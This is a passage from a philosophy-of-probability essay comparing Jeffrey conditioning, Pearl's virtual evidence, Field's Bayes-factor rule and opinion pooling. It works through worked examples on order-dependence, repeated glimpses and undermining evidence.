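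In a later paper, *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021), Jacobs shows that each rule improves a different measure. Pearl's rule increases the expected value of the input function, which Jacobs calls its validity. Jeffrey's rule reduces the divergence between the distribution the agent predicted and the one she received. Each rule need not improve the other's measure, so these theorems can't show that one rule is better.

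Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, compare the rules on repeated evidence. A disease affects 5% of people. A test for it is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone takes the test three times, and two results are positive and one negative. They wrote three short programs to calculate the probability that this person is ill:

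- Conditioning on all three results, which they associate with Pearl, gives 64%.
- Averaging the probability of illness after one positive test (49%) and after one negative test (0.6%), with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, gives 33%. This is Jeffrey's rule.
- Picking one of the three results at random, and conditioning on a single test having matched it, gives 9%.

With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative ones, the first program's answer rises to nearly 100%. The other two programs use only the proportion of positive results, so their answers stay the same.

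For a single patient whose test errors are independent, 64% is clearly right, since the other calculations ignore how many tests there were. Jacobs and Stein suggest that the difference between Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules may be whether one is learning about an individual or a population. But the 33% given by Jeffrey's rule is doubtful for a population too. If two-thirds of a large population tested positive, and the test had the stated error rates, about 73% of them would have to be ill. Jeffrey's rule gives a lower figure because it keeps the 49% chance of illness after a positive test, which was correct only while 5% of people were ill. The shift therefore violates rigidity, so Jeffrey's rule shouldn't be used here.

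### What a misreading costs

In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2023) discuss scientific measurements, where the uncertain report is typically a value with an error. If a table lists a time as 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds, the error may describe where the true time probably lies given the measurement, and for that case they recommend Jeffrey's rule. The error may instead describe how measurements scatter around the true time, and then virtual evidence is appropriate. They also consider distributional evidence, a newer method that treats the reported distribution itself as an observed event. It suits cases where the quantity actually varied and somebody measured the variation exactly.

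In each of three experiments, they stipulated which method was correct and checked what the others would give. In the simplest, an unknown x has a bell-shaped prior, a second quantity y equals x plus some noise, and a report places y around 2. They first set the prior for x around −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the noise at 1 and the error in the report at 2. Jeffrey's rule, which was correct by stipulation, centred x on −0.4, while virtual evidence with the same error centred it on about −4.7. They next set the prior around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, the noise at 2 and the error at 0.5, and the two methods gave indistinguishable results, with x near 1.7. The choice of method matters most when the report is vague and conflicts with the prior, as with the neighbour's call.

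The second experiment simulates a student who drops a ball one metre and times the fall to estimate gravity. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, but the true time is about 0.45. The student's timing error is 0.025 seconds, and the prior for gravity is uniform between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. Virtual evidence, which is correct by stipulation, and Jeffrey's rule both give a reasonable probability to the true value of 9.81, but distributional evidence gives it almost none.

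The third concerns a simulated planet based on Kepler-90g, which orbits its star every 210 days. Astronomers often estimate when a planet passed in front of its star, then use those estimates to work out its orbit. Munk and colleagues simulated seven passages, each with a timing error of 20 minutes, and treated Jeffrey's rule as correct. All three methods gave similar results for the shape and orientation of the orbit, but Jeffrey's rule gave a significantly different distribution for its period.

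Because these experiments stipulated the right answer each time, they measure how much harm a misreading would do, not how often scientists make one. But the paper's history suggests that the mistake is easy to make. In an earlier version, Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) used the same falling ball and the same stopwatch reading, with a slightly larger error, as a case where Jeffrey's rule was correct. There the error was the student's uncertainty about the true time given the reading. In the published version, it was the scatter of readings around the true time. Either can be written after a plus-or-minus sign, so the notation doesn't show which is meant.

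### Conditioning on the call itself

The owner is certain that the neighbour phoned and said what he said, so she could condition on that event without interpreting the 80%. To do this, she needs a view about when he makes such calls.

Suppose the neighbour is careful and makes a call like this on 20% of the weekends when the alarm rings and 0.1% of the weekends when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 200:1 in favour of the alarm. Conditioning on the call raises the probability of the alarm to .80 and of burglary to .39, the same figures she would have got by adopting his probability. Suppose instead that he is nervous and makes such a call on 20% of the weekends when the alarm rings and 5% of the weekends when it doesn't. The ratio is then 4:1, and the probability of burglary rises only to .036. He says the same words in both cases, and she uses them only to identify the kind of call.

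The careful neighbour may seem more realistic, since few people would phone a friend to report an alarm on one quiet weekend in twenty. If so, the 4:1 reading understates the evidence, because it takes account of the noise but not of the fact that he thought it worth a call. Also, .80 can be the right response only if such calls are rare. The alarm rings on only 1.94% of weekends, so if it had really rung on 80% of the occasions when he made such a call, he could make one on at most .0194/.80 of all weekends, or about one in forty. Munk and colleagues prove more generally that a Jeffrey shift is consistent with an agent's existing model only if some set of likelihoods would have produced it by conditioning.

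### Taking an expert's word

Conditioning on the report is the orthodox Bayesian answer, but Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, thinks it is too demanding for real people, such as policymakers who rely on scientists. In his example, a weather app reports, to the user's complete surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. To condition on this, she would have needed a prior probability that the app would report exactly 30%, and similar priors for every other expert, claim and figure. She may never have considered the possibility of a hurricane in London. The result would also depend on her own prior for a hurricane, which deserves little weight, and the 30% would have no direct influence on her credence.

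A standard remedy is to assume that the agent's probability for a claim, conditional on the expert's reporting a probability of x for it, is x. But the agent would still need to have considered the claim and the report in advance. The assumption also covers only reports of simple probabilities, and experts also report things like conditional probabilities and averages.

Roussos treats the report as a constraint on the agent's new credences, not as something she has credences about. If a trusted forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, she sets Q(rain) = .60 and uses Jeffrey conditioning to adjust everything else. If she has a .5 chance of being late for work when it rains and a .1 chance when it doesn't, her new probability of being late is (.5 × .60) + (.1 × .40) = .34, which she can calculate without a prior for rain. The same approach can handle a report of a conditional probability, but no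 known rule always gives a single set of new credences for more general reports. The approach also fails when experts disagree, because if she defers to one and then to another, the second expert's probability replaces the first's. Roussos doesn't think any model based on deference can solve that problem.

On Roussos's model, the homeowner should adopt .80 if she treats the neighbour as an expert on her alarm. Roussos defends deference by appealing to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things she calls 60% probable happen 60% of the time. Experts are rarely perfectly calibrated, but he argues that a layperson will usually do better by adopting their probabilities than by keeping her own. That is plausible for weather forecasters, who know far more than their audience about how often it rains. The neighbour knows more than the homeowner about the noise but less about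 the alarm, so she has no general reason to prefer his overall judgement to one that combines his knowledge with hers.

### What the neighbour would have to supply

To adopt the neighbour's probability, the owner would have to take into account everything relevant that she knows, including how rarely the alarm rings. A long record of similar calls could substitute for this if the alarm had rung on about 80% of those occasions.

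To supply a likelihood ratio, the neighbour would have to leave out his own opinion about how often alarms ring, and people who say how sure they are have probably not left it out. Suppose his probability for the alarm was .05 before he heard the noise and .80 afterwards. His odds went from 1:19 to 4:1, so the noise favoured the alarm by 76 to 1. Applying that ratio to the owner's prior gives a probability of .29 for burglary, but she could work this out only if he told her both of his probabilities. The same problem arises with a neural network's predictions, which usually reflect how common each outcome was in its training data. A programmer who enters such a prediction as a ratio may count those frequencies twice.

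Likelihood ratios are easier to get when someone has kept records. Marchetti and Antonucci give the example of a trial in which a test for sprained knee ligaments was positive for 17 of 23 patients with a sprain and 3 of 17 without one. A positive result therefore favours a sprain by about 4.2 to 1, which raises a prior probability of .20 to about .51. Because the trial had only 40 patients, Marchetti and Antonucci prefer a range for each likelihood, which allows ratios from about 3.2 to 4.5.

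To calculate a likelihood ratio for the call itself, the owner would need records of the neighbour's behaviour, including the weekends when the alarm was silent and he didn't phone. He probably hasn't kept any, so she would have to estimate the ratio from what she knows of him.

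## Two looks at the same cloth: order and repetition

The neighbour's 80% could be a new probability or a likelihood ratio. This choice also matters when an agent combines several uncertain inputs, because updating on likelihood ratios leads to the same credences in any order, while updating on new probabilities often doesn't.

### An example where order matters

Suppose the shopkeeper takes a silk or wool cloth from a drawer by candlelight. Her credences are .30 for green silk, .20 for green wool, .20 for silk in another colour and .30 for wool in another colour, so green and silk each start at .50. She looks once at the weave and once at the colour, and each look gives her a Jeffrey shift.

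Suppose she looks at the weave first, which sets her credence in silk to .60. Jeffrey's rule multiplies both silk credences by 1.2 and both wool credences by .8. Green rises to .52, because silk is evidence for green. She then looks at the colour, which sets green to .60 and raises silk from .60 to .615. If she looks at the colour first and the weave second, green ends at .615 and silk at .60.

| | Green silk | Green wool | Other silk | Other wool | Green | Silk |
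|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | .300 | .200 | .200 | .300 | .500 | .500 |
| Silk to .60, then green to .60 | .415 | .185 | .200 | .200 | .600 | .615 |
| Green to .60, then silk to .60 | .415 | .200 | .185 | .200 | .615 | .600 |
| A 3:2 ratio for each, in either order | .429 | .190 | .190 | .190 | .619 | .619 |

Suppose each look sets its own cells to the same new probabilities whether it comes first or second. Diaconis and Zabell showed in 1982 that order is then irrelevant exactly when neither shift, made first, would change the probabilities of the other partition's cells. They called this condition Jeffrey independence. The shopkeeper's looks don't meet it because a shift towards silk raises the probability of green from .50 to .52.

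Order matters most when both looks concern the same partition. If one look sets green to .60 and another sets it to .30, she ends with whichever figure came last, and the earlier look has no effect on the result. When reports conflict like this, Munk and colleagues suggest averaging the two distributions and updating once on the average.

The last row of the table treats each look as a likelihood ratio of 3:2, one in favour of silk and the other in favour of green. She multiplies her credences in the four kinds of cloth by 9, 6, 6 and 4, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The order of the looks makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) proves this in general for Pearl's method. Order makes no difference to conditioning either, because it multiplies the credence of each possibility by 1 or 0 before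 rescaling.

The two descriptions are equivalent for the first look, because moving the probability of green from .50 to .60 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3:2. They differ for the second, because silk has by then raised that probability to .52. From there, a Bayes factor of 3:2 gives .619, while a shift to .60 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 1.38.

### Field's input rule

The philosopher Hartry Field turned this observation into an input rule in 1978. On his proposal, each experience comes with a partition and a fixed set of Bayes factors. Where the partition is just E and not-E, and β is the factor in favour of E, the new probability is

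Q(E) = βP(E) / [βP(E) + P(not-E)].

Jeffrey's rule then updates everything else.

Carnap had already complained in his letters to Jeffrey that a new probability reflects all of an agent's evidence. Field wanted a number that reflects only the latest look. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) suggest thinking of β as the odds that someone with no prior opinion would adopt after that look. If β is 4, such a person moves from .50 to .80. The calculation is the same as for virtual evidence with weights of β and 1.

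Schwarz made a tag's likelihoods part of the agent's prior state, so they can change as she learns. Field attached his factors to the experience itself, which means the same glimpse must always have the same β.

### The same glimpse five times

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that this gives absurd results when an experience is repeated. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* adds numbers to his example. Someone glimpses a tablecloth in a dim room, and her credence that it is green rises from .2 to .4. She then immediately has an identical glimpse, which should hardly change her credence further.

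The first glimpse raised the odds of green from 1:4 to 2:3, so β is 8/3. If the second glimpse has the same β, it raises the probability of green to .64. A third raises it to .83, a fourth to .93 and a fifth to .97. Five such glimpses would make her almost certain that the cloth is green, even though after the first she thought it probably wasn't.

Those figures would be correct if the glimpses were independent given the colour. That might be roughly true if five people each saw the cloth in a different light and reported what they saw. But if a blue cloth looks green by this candle, it will keep looking green, so looking again by the same candle won't expose the mistake.

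Conditioning handles the repetition correctly if the observer can describe what she saw. Suppose a green cloth looks greenish in this light with probability .8 and a cloth of another colour does so with probability .3. After one greenish glimpse, her credence in green is

(.8 × .2) / [(.8 × .2) + (.3 × .8)] = .4.

To update on the second glimpse, she needs the probability that the cloth looks greenish again, given its colour and that it looked greenish before. If the light and her eyes haven't changed, this is close to 1 for every colour. The likelihood ratio is then also close to 1, so her probability that the cloth is green stays at about .4. Even if she puts the probability of a second greenish glimpse at .95 for a green cloth and .90 for any other, her probability for green rises only to .41.

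So the right Bayes factor for a glimpse depends on what the observer has already seen. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that letting β vary with her credences just before the glimpse may not repair Field's rule, because those credences may not hold the necessary information. A credence of .4 in green could have come from an identical glimpse, from a very different experience or from no experience at all. Her memory of the first glimpse won't supply the missing information if, as Jeffrey argued, she has no sentence that describes it exactly.

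The problem arises even if the glimpses aren't identical. If a cat came out from under the table before the second glimpse, that glimpse should still hardly affect her opinion of the cloth. The essay concludes, while admitting that its arguments aren't conclusive, that an agent's old credences and her new experience don't together determine what she should believe. If so, no input rule can work for an agent who has credences only about ordinary matters and never becomes certain of an observation. A robot with Schwarz's tags would avoid the problem, because it could store the first tag and assign the second a low or high probability given the first. A person would need something in her memory that served the same purpose.

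Some of the trouble comes from attaching the glimpse directly to the colour. Suppose instead that it shifts the probabilities on a two-cell partition, according to whether or not the cloth would normally look greenish in this light. Let the probabilities of a greenish look given each colour be .8 and .3 as before, and let every glimpse multiply the odds of the first cell by 10, a finite factor that allows for momentary slips of the eye. Then the first glimpse raises the probability of green from .2 to .357, the second raises it to .395, and further glimpses can never raise it above .4. Using the same factor each time does no harm here, because slips are more or less independent from one glimpse to the next. But the observer could choose this partition only because she already knew that the candle would have the same effect each time, and she would need a different partition if somebody lit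 a lamp.

### Wagner's theorem

Field had shown that fixed Bayes factors are sufficient to make order irrelevant. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, showed that under weak conditions they are also necessary.

Suppose two agents start with the same credences P. The first makes a Jeffrey shift on a partition E₁, …, Eₙ and then one on a partition F₁, …, Fₘ, and ends with credences R. The second makes a shift on the F partition and then one on the E partition, and ends with R′. Write β(Eᵢ : Eₖ) for the Bayes factor between two cells in the first agent's E shift, and β′(Eᵢ : Eₖ) for the corresponding factor in the second agent's, and do the same for the F cells. If

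β(Eᵢ : Eₖ) = β′(Eᵢ : Eₖ) and β(Fⱼ : Fₗ) = β′(Fⱼ : Fₗ)

for all the cells, then R = R′. Conversely, if R = R′, then all these equalities hold, provided that P meets two conditions. For any two E cells there must be some F cell that has a positive probability of being true together with each of them, and for any two F cells there must be such an E cell.

The cloth shows why the converse is true. The look at the weave changes the credence in every silk possibility by the same factor, so it can't alter the ratio of green silk to other silk. Any change in that ratio must come from the look at the colour. If both orders finish with the same credences, the look at the colour changed the ratio by the same factor in both. This argument works only if silk of both colours is possible, which the first condition guarantees. In the first order in the table, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.08, a factor of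 1.38, and in the second it rises to 2.25, a factor of 1.5. Because these factors differ, the final credences had to differ too.

Wagner concluded that the worry about order was unjustified. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, he traces the worry to two assumptions. He accepts the first, that two agents who begin with the same credences and learn the same things in different orders should end with the same credences. He calls "profoundly mistaken" the second, that learning the same thing means arriving at the same new probabilities.

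The postscript also corrects Jeffrey. In the essay named in its title, he tried to simplify Field's formula by using the ratio of each cell's new probability to its old one, which Carnap called a relevance quotient. He claimed that order never matters if these quotients stay fixed. But a quotient can't be applied to every prior, since a probability above one half, for instance, can't double.

The same problem arises with the 3:2 looks at the cloth. When the look at the weave comes first, the look at the colour takes green from .52 to .619 and the other colours from .48 to .381, so the quotients are 1.190 and .794. To reverse the order, Jeffrey would have applied these quotients to the original probabilities of .50 and .50. The results are .595 and .397, which can't be the new probabilities because they add up to .992. In Jeffrey's own example the total was 441/437. Dividing the results by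 their total gives the correct .60 and .40. This changes the quotients but not the Bayes factors. Jeffrey worked out this remedy after he learned of the mistake, but he never published it.

Wagner's theorem doesn't answer Garber's objection to Field's rule. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* notes that the theorem's conditions fail when both glimpses shift credences over the same partition, since no cloth is both green and not green. An observer can give the first glimpse a factor of 8/3 and the second a factor of 1. She'll then reach .4 whichever of the two identical glimpses comes first, so her final credence doesn't depend on their order even though the glimpse has no fixed factor.

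Agents can also easily achieve order-independence while responding badly to evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a "stubborn" agent who ignores every experience, so all her Bayes factors are 1. Another agent inverts β and treats evidence for green as evidence against it. Both meet Wagner's requirement. Jonathan Weisberg had earlier used the theorem to argue that Jeffrey's rule can't combine order-independence with a proper sensitivity to background beliefs.

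### Reversing the numbers and reversing the experiences

Lange (2000) defended Jeffrey's rule differently in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*. He accepted that the order of the numerical inputs can matter, but argued that this is not a defect because reversing the inputs doesn't reverse the order of the experiences behind them.

The look at the colour raises the probability of green from .52 to .60 when it comes second, and from .50 to .60 when it comes first. The larger rise must have come from a slightly clearer view of a green cloth, so the two rows of the table that end differently involve different looks. A person who had the same two experiences in the opposite order would not have entered .60 both times. If the requirement is that the order of *information* makes no difference, the table does not violate it.

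Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that Lange's defence only moves the defect elsewhere. The defence implies that the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ from the inputs to conditioning in a way that makes them defective. The rule is at fault either because the order of its inputs matters or because it has the wrong kind of inputs.

Lange's reply has merit. It shows that Jeffrey's rule doesn't mishandle the same information when it arrives in different orders, but it also implies that the rule's usual inputs don't represent that information. An input of ".60 for green" doesn't identify what a look at the cloth contributed unless we also know the observer's earlier credence. By contrast, someone who learns for certain that the cloth is silk can condition on "the cloth is silk" whether she learns it first or last.

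Bayes factors are better inputs in this respect, since a factor of 3:2 in favour of green describes the same contribution in either order. But Garber's observer needs a factor of 8/3 for her first glimpse and about 1 for her second, so the experience alone doesn't determine the Bayes factor either. The factor measures what the experience adds to what she has already learned.

### Merging opinions

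Pettigrew and Weisberg apply the demand for order-independence to other people's opinions. Suppose you are 40% confident that candidate X will win an election, and you read a column by someone equally competent and well informed who is 80% confident. You might average the two, move to 60%, and then use Jeffrey conditioning to adjust your other credences. They call this two-step procedure Jeffrey pooling. Like Roussos's deference, it is offered for people who can't easily condition on the report itself.

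Now suppose a second column gives candidate Y, who is running for another seat, a 60% chance. Before reading either column, your credences are .3 that both win, .1 that only X does, .2 that only Y does and .4 that neither does. If you split the difference each time and read about X first, you end at .603 for X and .592 for Y. If you read about Y first, you end at .610 for X and .627 for Y. It seems wrong for your final credences to depend on which column you read first.

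The alternative is a rule called upco, or multiplicative pooling. If your probability for E is P(E) and the columnist's is C(E), the merged probability is

Q(E) = P(E)C(E) / [P(E)C(E) + P(not-E)C(not-E)].

This combines 40% and 80% into about 73%. With both columns, you end at 22/29 (about .76) for X and 21/29 (about .72) for Y, in either order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules with four further properties, only upco always makes Jeffrey pooling independent of order. First, when one of the two opinions is 50%, raising the other raises the result. Second, two opinions of 50% combine to give 50%. Third, small changes in an opinion do not cause sudden jumps in the result. Fourth, swapping the two people's opinions does not change the result, which is why the theorem applies to people who are equally competent and well informed. Pettigrew and Weisberg also assume that the result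 depends only on the two probabilities.

Upco is Field's formula with the columnist's odds in place of β. It treats 80% as a likelihood ratio of 4:1, as the homeowner did when she took her neighbour's 80% to describe the strength of the noise. A version of Garber's objection therefore applies. If you and the columnist are both at 40%, upco moves you to 31%. That is right if you each started at 50% and then found separate evidence against X. But if you both got your 40% from the same poll, you have learned nothing from each other and should stay at 40%.

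Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that the evidence behind an opinion can matter, and they recommend upco only where their assumptions are reasonable. They also think order sometimes matters. For example, if you interview two pundits in person, the second may be so insulted at not being asked first that he gives you a wild answer.

The merged probability also depends on the partition. Suppose ten candidates are running for one seat and you give each of them 10%. A columnist gives one of them, X, 50% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If you apply upco to all ten candidates, you adopt the columnist's 50% for X. If you apply it to "X wins" and "X loses", the columnist's 50% is neutral, so you stay at 10%.

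Another requirement about order is that people who share an experience should get the same answer whether they update on it and then merge their opinions, or merge first and then update. A pooling method that meets this requirement is called externally Bayesian. Wagner (2010) proved that a method is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning on fixed Bayes factors. Upco is not. Suppose two shopkeepers are each at .2 for green and share a glimpse with a factor of 8/3. If they update first, each moves to .4 and upco then gives .31. If they merge first, upco gives .06 and the glimpse raises this to .14. The results differ because updating first counts the shared glimpse twice. Taking the square root of the product of their odds avoids this and gives .4 both ways, but this geometric rule is one of those that fail Pettigrew and Weisberg's test for separate columns.

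## A cloth under deceptive lighting: evidence that is later undermined

In Garber's example, a second glimpse by the same candle adds almost nothing, because whatever misled the observer the first time would mislead her again. An observer can also learn afterwards that her first look was unreliable. Suppose the shopkeeper sees a cloth under an unfamiliar lamp and becomes fairly confident that it is green because it looks green. Then an electrician tells her that under this lamp a cloth is as likely to look green as not, whatever its real colour. This is not evidence about the cloth's colour, but it removes her reason to think the cloth is green, so her confidence should return to what it was before she looked.

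Philosophers call this undermining, or undercutting. The later information weakens a belief by discrediting the experience behind it. An invoice for violet cloth would also make the shopkeeper less confident that the cloth is green, but by supporting the rival belief that it is violet.

Miller (2016) describes a parent who doesn't know whether his daughter's new bike is green, or whether he is on drugs that distort his colour vision. Neither question bears on the other at first, but once the bike has looked green to him, any reason to suspect he is on the drugs is also a reason to doubt that the bike is green. In Konek's *The Art of Learning*, someone who has been reading for an hour feels her left arm tingle and fears a heart attack, until a stranger points out that she has been leaning on that elbow the whole time. The position of her elbow was no evidence about her heart before the tingling,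 but learning about it now is a great relief, because a pinched nerve would explain what she felt.

In each case the experience connects two previously unrelated matters. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule can't make this connection.

### What the shopkeeper should believe

Suppose that before looking, she assigns probability .5 to the cloth being green and .1 to the light being deceptive, and regards the two as independent. In good light, a green cloth looks green with probability .9, and a cloth of another colour looks green with probability .1. In deceptive light, a cloth of any colour looks green with probability .5.

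| Combination | Before the look | Probability of a green look | After, updating all four | After, shifting colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, good light | .45 | .9 | .81 | .774 |
| Not green, good light | .45 | .1 | .09 | .126 |
| Green, deceptive light | .05 | .5 | .05 | .086 |
| Not green, deceptive light | .05 | .5 | .05 | .014 |

To update all four combinations, she multiplies each prior by the probability that the cloth would look green in that case, then divides by the sum of the products, which is .5. The probability that the cloth is green rises to .81 + .05 = .86. If she then learns that the light is deceptive, only the last two rows remain. They are equally probable, so the probability of green falls back to .5.

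The final column treats the look as a Jeffrey shift on colour alone, with new probabilities of .86 for green and .14 for not green. Jeffrey's rule keeps the ratio of good to deceptive light at nine to one within each colour. The electrician's news that the light is deceptive therefore does not change her opinion of the cloth, because the probability of green is then .086/.100, which is still .86.

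### Weisberg's argument

The failure doesn't depend on these numbers. Let G be the proposition that the cloth is green and D the proposition that the light is deceptive. At the start they are independent:

P(D|G) = P(D|not-G) = P(D).

The look then produces a Jeffrey shift on G and not-G. By rigidity, the probabilities given each cell stay the same:

Q(D|G) = P(D|G) and Q(D|not-G) = P(D|not-G).

Both of these equal P(D), so their average, Q(D), does too. D and G are therefore still independent after the look. Independence holds in both directions, which means that

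Q(G|D) = Q(G).

Conditioning on D therefore doesn't change the probability that G had after the look. Becoming certain that the cloth is green wouldn't help the shopkeeper either, because no later conditioning could then make her doubt it.

Weisberg combined this argument with the requirement that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. If the electrician speaks first, the shopkeeper knows that the light is deceptive when she looks, so she should ignore the look and stay at .5. If she looks first and shifts on colour alone, she ends at .86. Her final opinion depends on the order, even though the look and the news are the same in both cases.

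She could remove the difference by giving the look the same Bayes factor in both cases, .86/.14 or about 6.1, as Field's rule requires. But then her credence would rise to .86 even when she knew beforehand that the look was worthless. Weisberg's dilemma is that either the force of an experience depends on background beliefs (confirmational holism) and order matters, or order does not matter and the agent ignores background beliefs she ought to take into account.

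Updating the probabilities of all four combinations avoids both problems here. The look has the same four likelihoods whether it comes first or second, and she ends at .5 in either order. But its effect on the probabilities of the colours still depends on how likely she thinks it is that the light is deceptive. The Bayes factor for green is 6.1 if she gives deceptive light a probability of .1, about 2.3 if she gives it .5, and 1 if she is certain of it.

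### Conditioning on how the cloth looked

A dogmatic probabilist would reply that the shopkeeper should have conditioned on "the cloth looked green", and that the four likelihoods would then have given her the correct answer. This reply works in the lamp case if such a coarse description captures her evidence.

Gallow argues in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* that retreating to appearances only postpones the problem. Suppose she later learns that somebody had given her a drug that makes people unreliable judges of how colours appear to them. Before she looked, whether she had been drugged was independent of how the cloth would appear. After conditioning on "it looked green", she is certain of the appearance, so learning about the drug can't make her doubt it. She could retreat again, to "it appeared to look green", but a holist will describe something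 that undermines that too.

Someone who thinks people can't be wrong about appearances won't accept the example of the drug. Gallow doesn't insist on it. He claims only that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, as usually applied, are inconsistent with the view that later evidence can sometimes undermine beliefs formed directly from experience. Jeffrey can't easily dismiss that view, since he denied that knowledge must rest on certainties about appearances.

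### Did Weisberg misapply the rule?

In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) replied that Weisberg had applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. He argued that with a suitable partition, the rule allows later undermining in just the way Weisberg demands.

The table confirms this. Before the look, the probability of deceptive light was .1 given either colour. After the correct update, it is .05/.86, or about .06, if the cloth is green, and .05/.14, or about .36, if it is not. It rises in the second case because a cloth of another colour that looks green is a sign that something is wrong with the light. The failure of rigidity is easy to miss because the rise in one cell exactly offsets the fall in the other, leaving the overall probability of deceptive light at .1.

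Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, explains what the colour partition leaves out. In his version, Sophia is .1 confident that a sock is red, looks at it and becomes .9 confident. She then learns that the lighting makes all socks look red. Huber points out that a Jeffrey shift is supposed to describe completely how the experience directly affected her beliefs. If it changed only her credences about the colour, and she had no earlier expectations about what would happen, then she has no idea that she got her new confidence by looking. For all she believes, it came from testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so learning about the lighting gives her no reason to change her mind about the sock.

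Weisberg later extended his argument to ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, two alternatives to the probabilistic treatment of belief. Huber thinks the same reply works for them. On his view, a factor can undermine a belief only if the original experience also affected the agent's attitude to that factor. Either the factor was already correlated with the cells of the partition, or the partition should have included it. Weisberg's example may therefore limit when Jeffrey's rule applies, but it doesn't show that the rule is invalid. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* also approaches the problem through rigidity.

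According to Konek, a partition is fine enough exactly when the experience is equally probable throughout each cell. The colour partition fails because a green cloth looks green with probability .9 in good light and .5 in deceptive light. Konek's conclusion is much less comfortable than Huber's. For almost any experience, some circumstance would make the agent's response unreliable. If learning of that circumstance ought to undermine the resulting belief, the natural partition is nearly always too coarse, and Jeffrey's rule almost never applies to it.

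Some calculations on the colour partition are still correct. Suppose a green cloth sells with probability .4 and any other cloth with probability .8, whatever the light in the shop. Both updates in the table then give a probability of .456 for a sale. *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize* distinguishes good uses of the rule from bad ones with d-separation, a test from causal diagrams. In a diagram of this case, arrows run from the colour to the look and to the sale, and from the light to the look. Once the colour is fixed, nothing connects the look with the sale, but an arrow still connects the light with the look. So the colour partition is adequate for predicting a sale, but not for anything about the light.

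Even the prediction about the sale is reliable only until someone mentions the lamp. After the electrician's news, the probability of a sale should rise to .6, because there is now an even chance that the cloth is some other colour. A shopkeeper who had updated on colour alone would still put it at .456.

### What the right partition costs

Wagner and Huber are right that Jeffrey's rule gives the correct answer when the input is .81, .09, .05 and .05. But those numbers came from the likelihoods in the table, which describe how a look depends on both the colour and the light, and not from the rule. The rule could equally have been applied to the final column's .774, .126, .086 and .014 on the same four cells. It therefore doesn't settle which column to use as the input, and that choice is the problem that the lamp posed.

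The partition also grows quickly. Two colours and ten yes-or-no sources of error, such as the lamp, the drug or a tinted window, give 2,048 combinations. The shopkeeper would need a new probability for each after every look. She would also have to think of the sources of error in advance, but undermining often comes as a surprise.

If she keeps subdividing the cells, she reaches the finest partition, where each cell settles every question and rigidity can't fail. With finitely many possibilities, any change from one coherent set of credences to another counts as a Jeffrey shift on this partition, as long as it doesn't raise any credence from zero.

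So when the electrician exposes the lamp, Jeffrey's rule on the finest partition allows the shopkeeper's credence to fall from .86 to .5, stay at .86 or rise to .99. This weakens the defence considerably, because the rule avoids the definite but wrong answer about the light that it gives on the colour partition only by giving no answer. The useful partitions lie between these extremes, and choosing one requires a view about what the experience depends on.

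Huber accepts something close to this. He says that experience, not methodology, determines which of an agent's beliefs an experience affects directly. That is a fair account of what Jeffrey's rule was for, but it gives the agent no way to tell whether her experience has affected the right beliefs.

### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow proposes a rule for experiences whose evidence depends on which background theory is true. In his example, a cube looks red to Sabeen, who had thought it equally likely to be red or green and was .9 confident that the lighting was normal. Her evidence is that the cube is red if the lighting is normal, but she has no evidence about its colour if the lighting is a trick.

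An experience of this kind supplies a list of pairs, each with a theory T and the evidence E that the agent has if T is true. Where the theories form a partition, Gallow's basic rule is

Q(H) = P(H|T₁ & E₁)P(T₁) + … + P(H|Tₙ & Eₙ)P(Tₙ).

The agent conditions separately within each theory and doesn't change the probabilities of the theories themselves. Sabeen's probability for red becomes (1 × .9) + (.5 × .1) = .95. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, it falls to .5.

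Gallow distinguishes his rule from conditioning on the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", which he thinks Wagner's reply implicitly suggests. That statement rules out only a green cube in normal lighting, which had a probability of .45. The probability of trick lighting would then rise from .10 to .10/.55, or about .18. But the cube was no more likely to look red under trick lighting than under normal lighting, so its looking red shouldn't make her suspicious. The probability would rise by the same amount if the cube looked green. Someone who knew this could sell her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99 before she looks and buy it back for $90 afterwards, making $9 whatever she sees.

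Gallow points out two weaknesses in the basic rule. First, its results can depend on the order of experiences. His solution is for the agent to keep her initial credences and, after each experience, update them afresh on all her theory-dependent evidence combined. Second, the rule never changes the probability of a theory. If trick lighting were twice as likely to make the cube look red as not, the cube's looking red should be some evidence of trick lighting. Gallow's extended rule changes a theory's probability according to how well it predicted the evidence, counting only evidence that the agent received according to all the theories. The cube looked red according to both theories, so the probability of trick lighting rises from .10 to about .13.

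Huber shows that both versions are special cases of Jeffrey conditioning on a finer partition. For Sabeen, the new probabilities are .9 for a red cube in normal lighting, 0 for a green cube in normal lighting and .1 for trick lighting. The drawback is that no later conditioning can raise the zero, so she can never come to believe that the lighting was normal and the cube was green. To avoid this, she would have needed a further theory from the start, such as that the lighting was normal but she misperceived the color.

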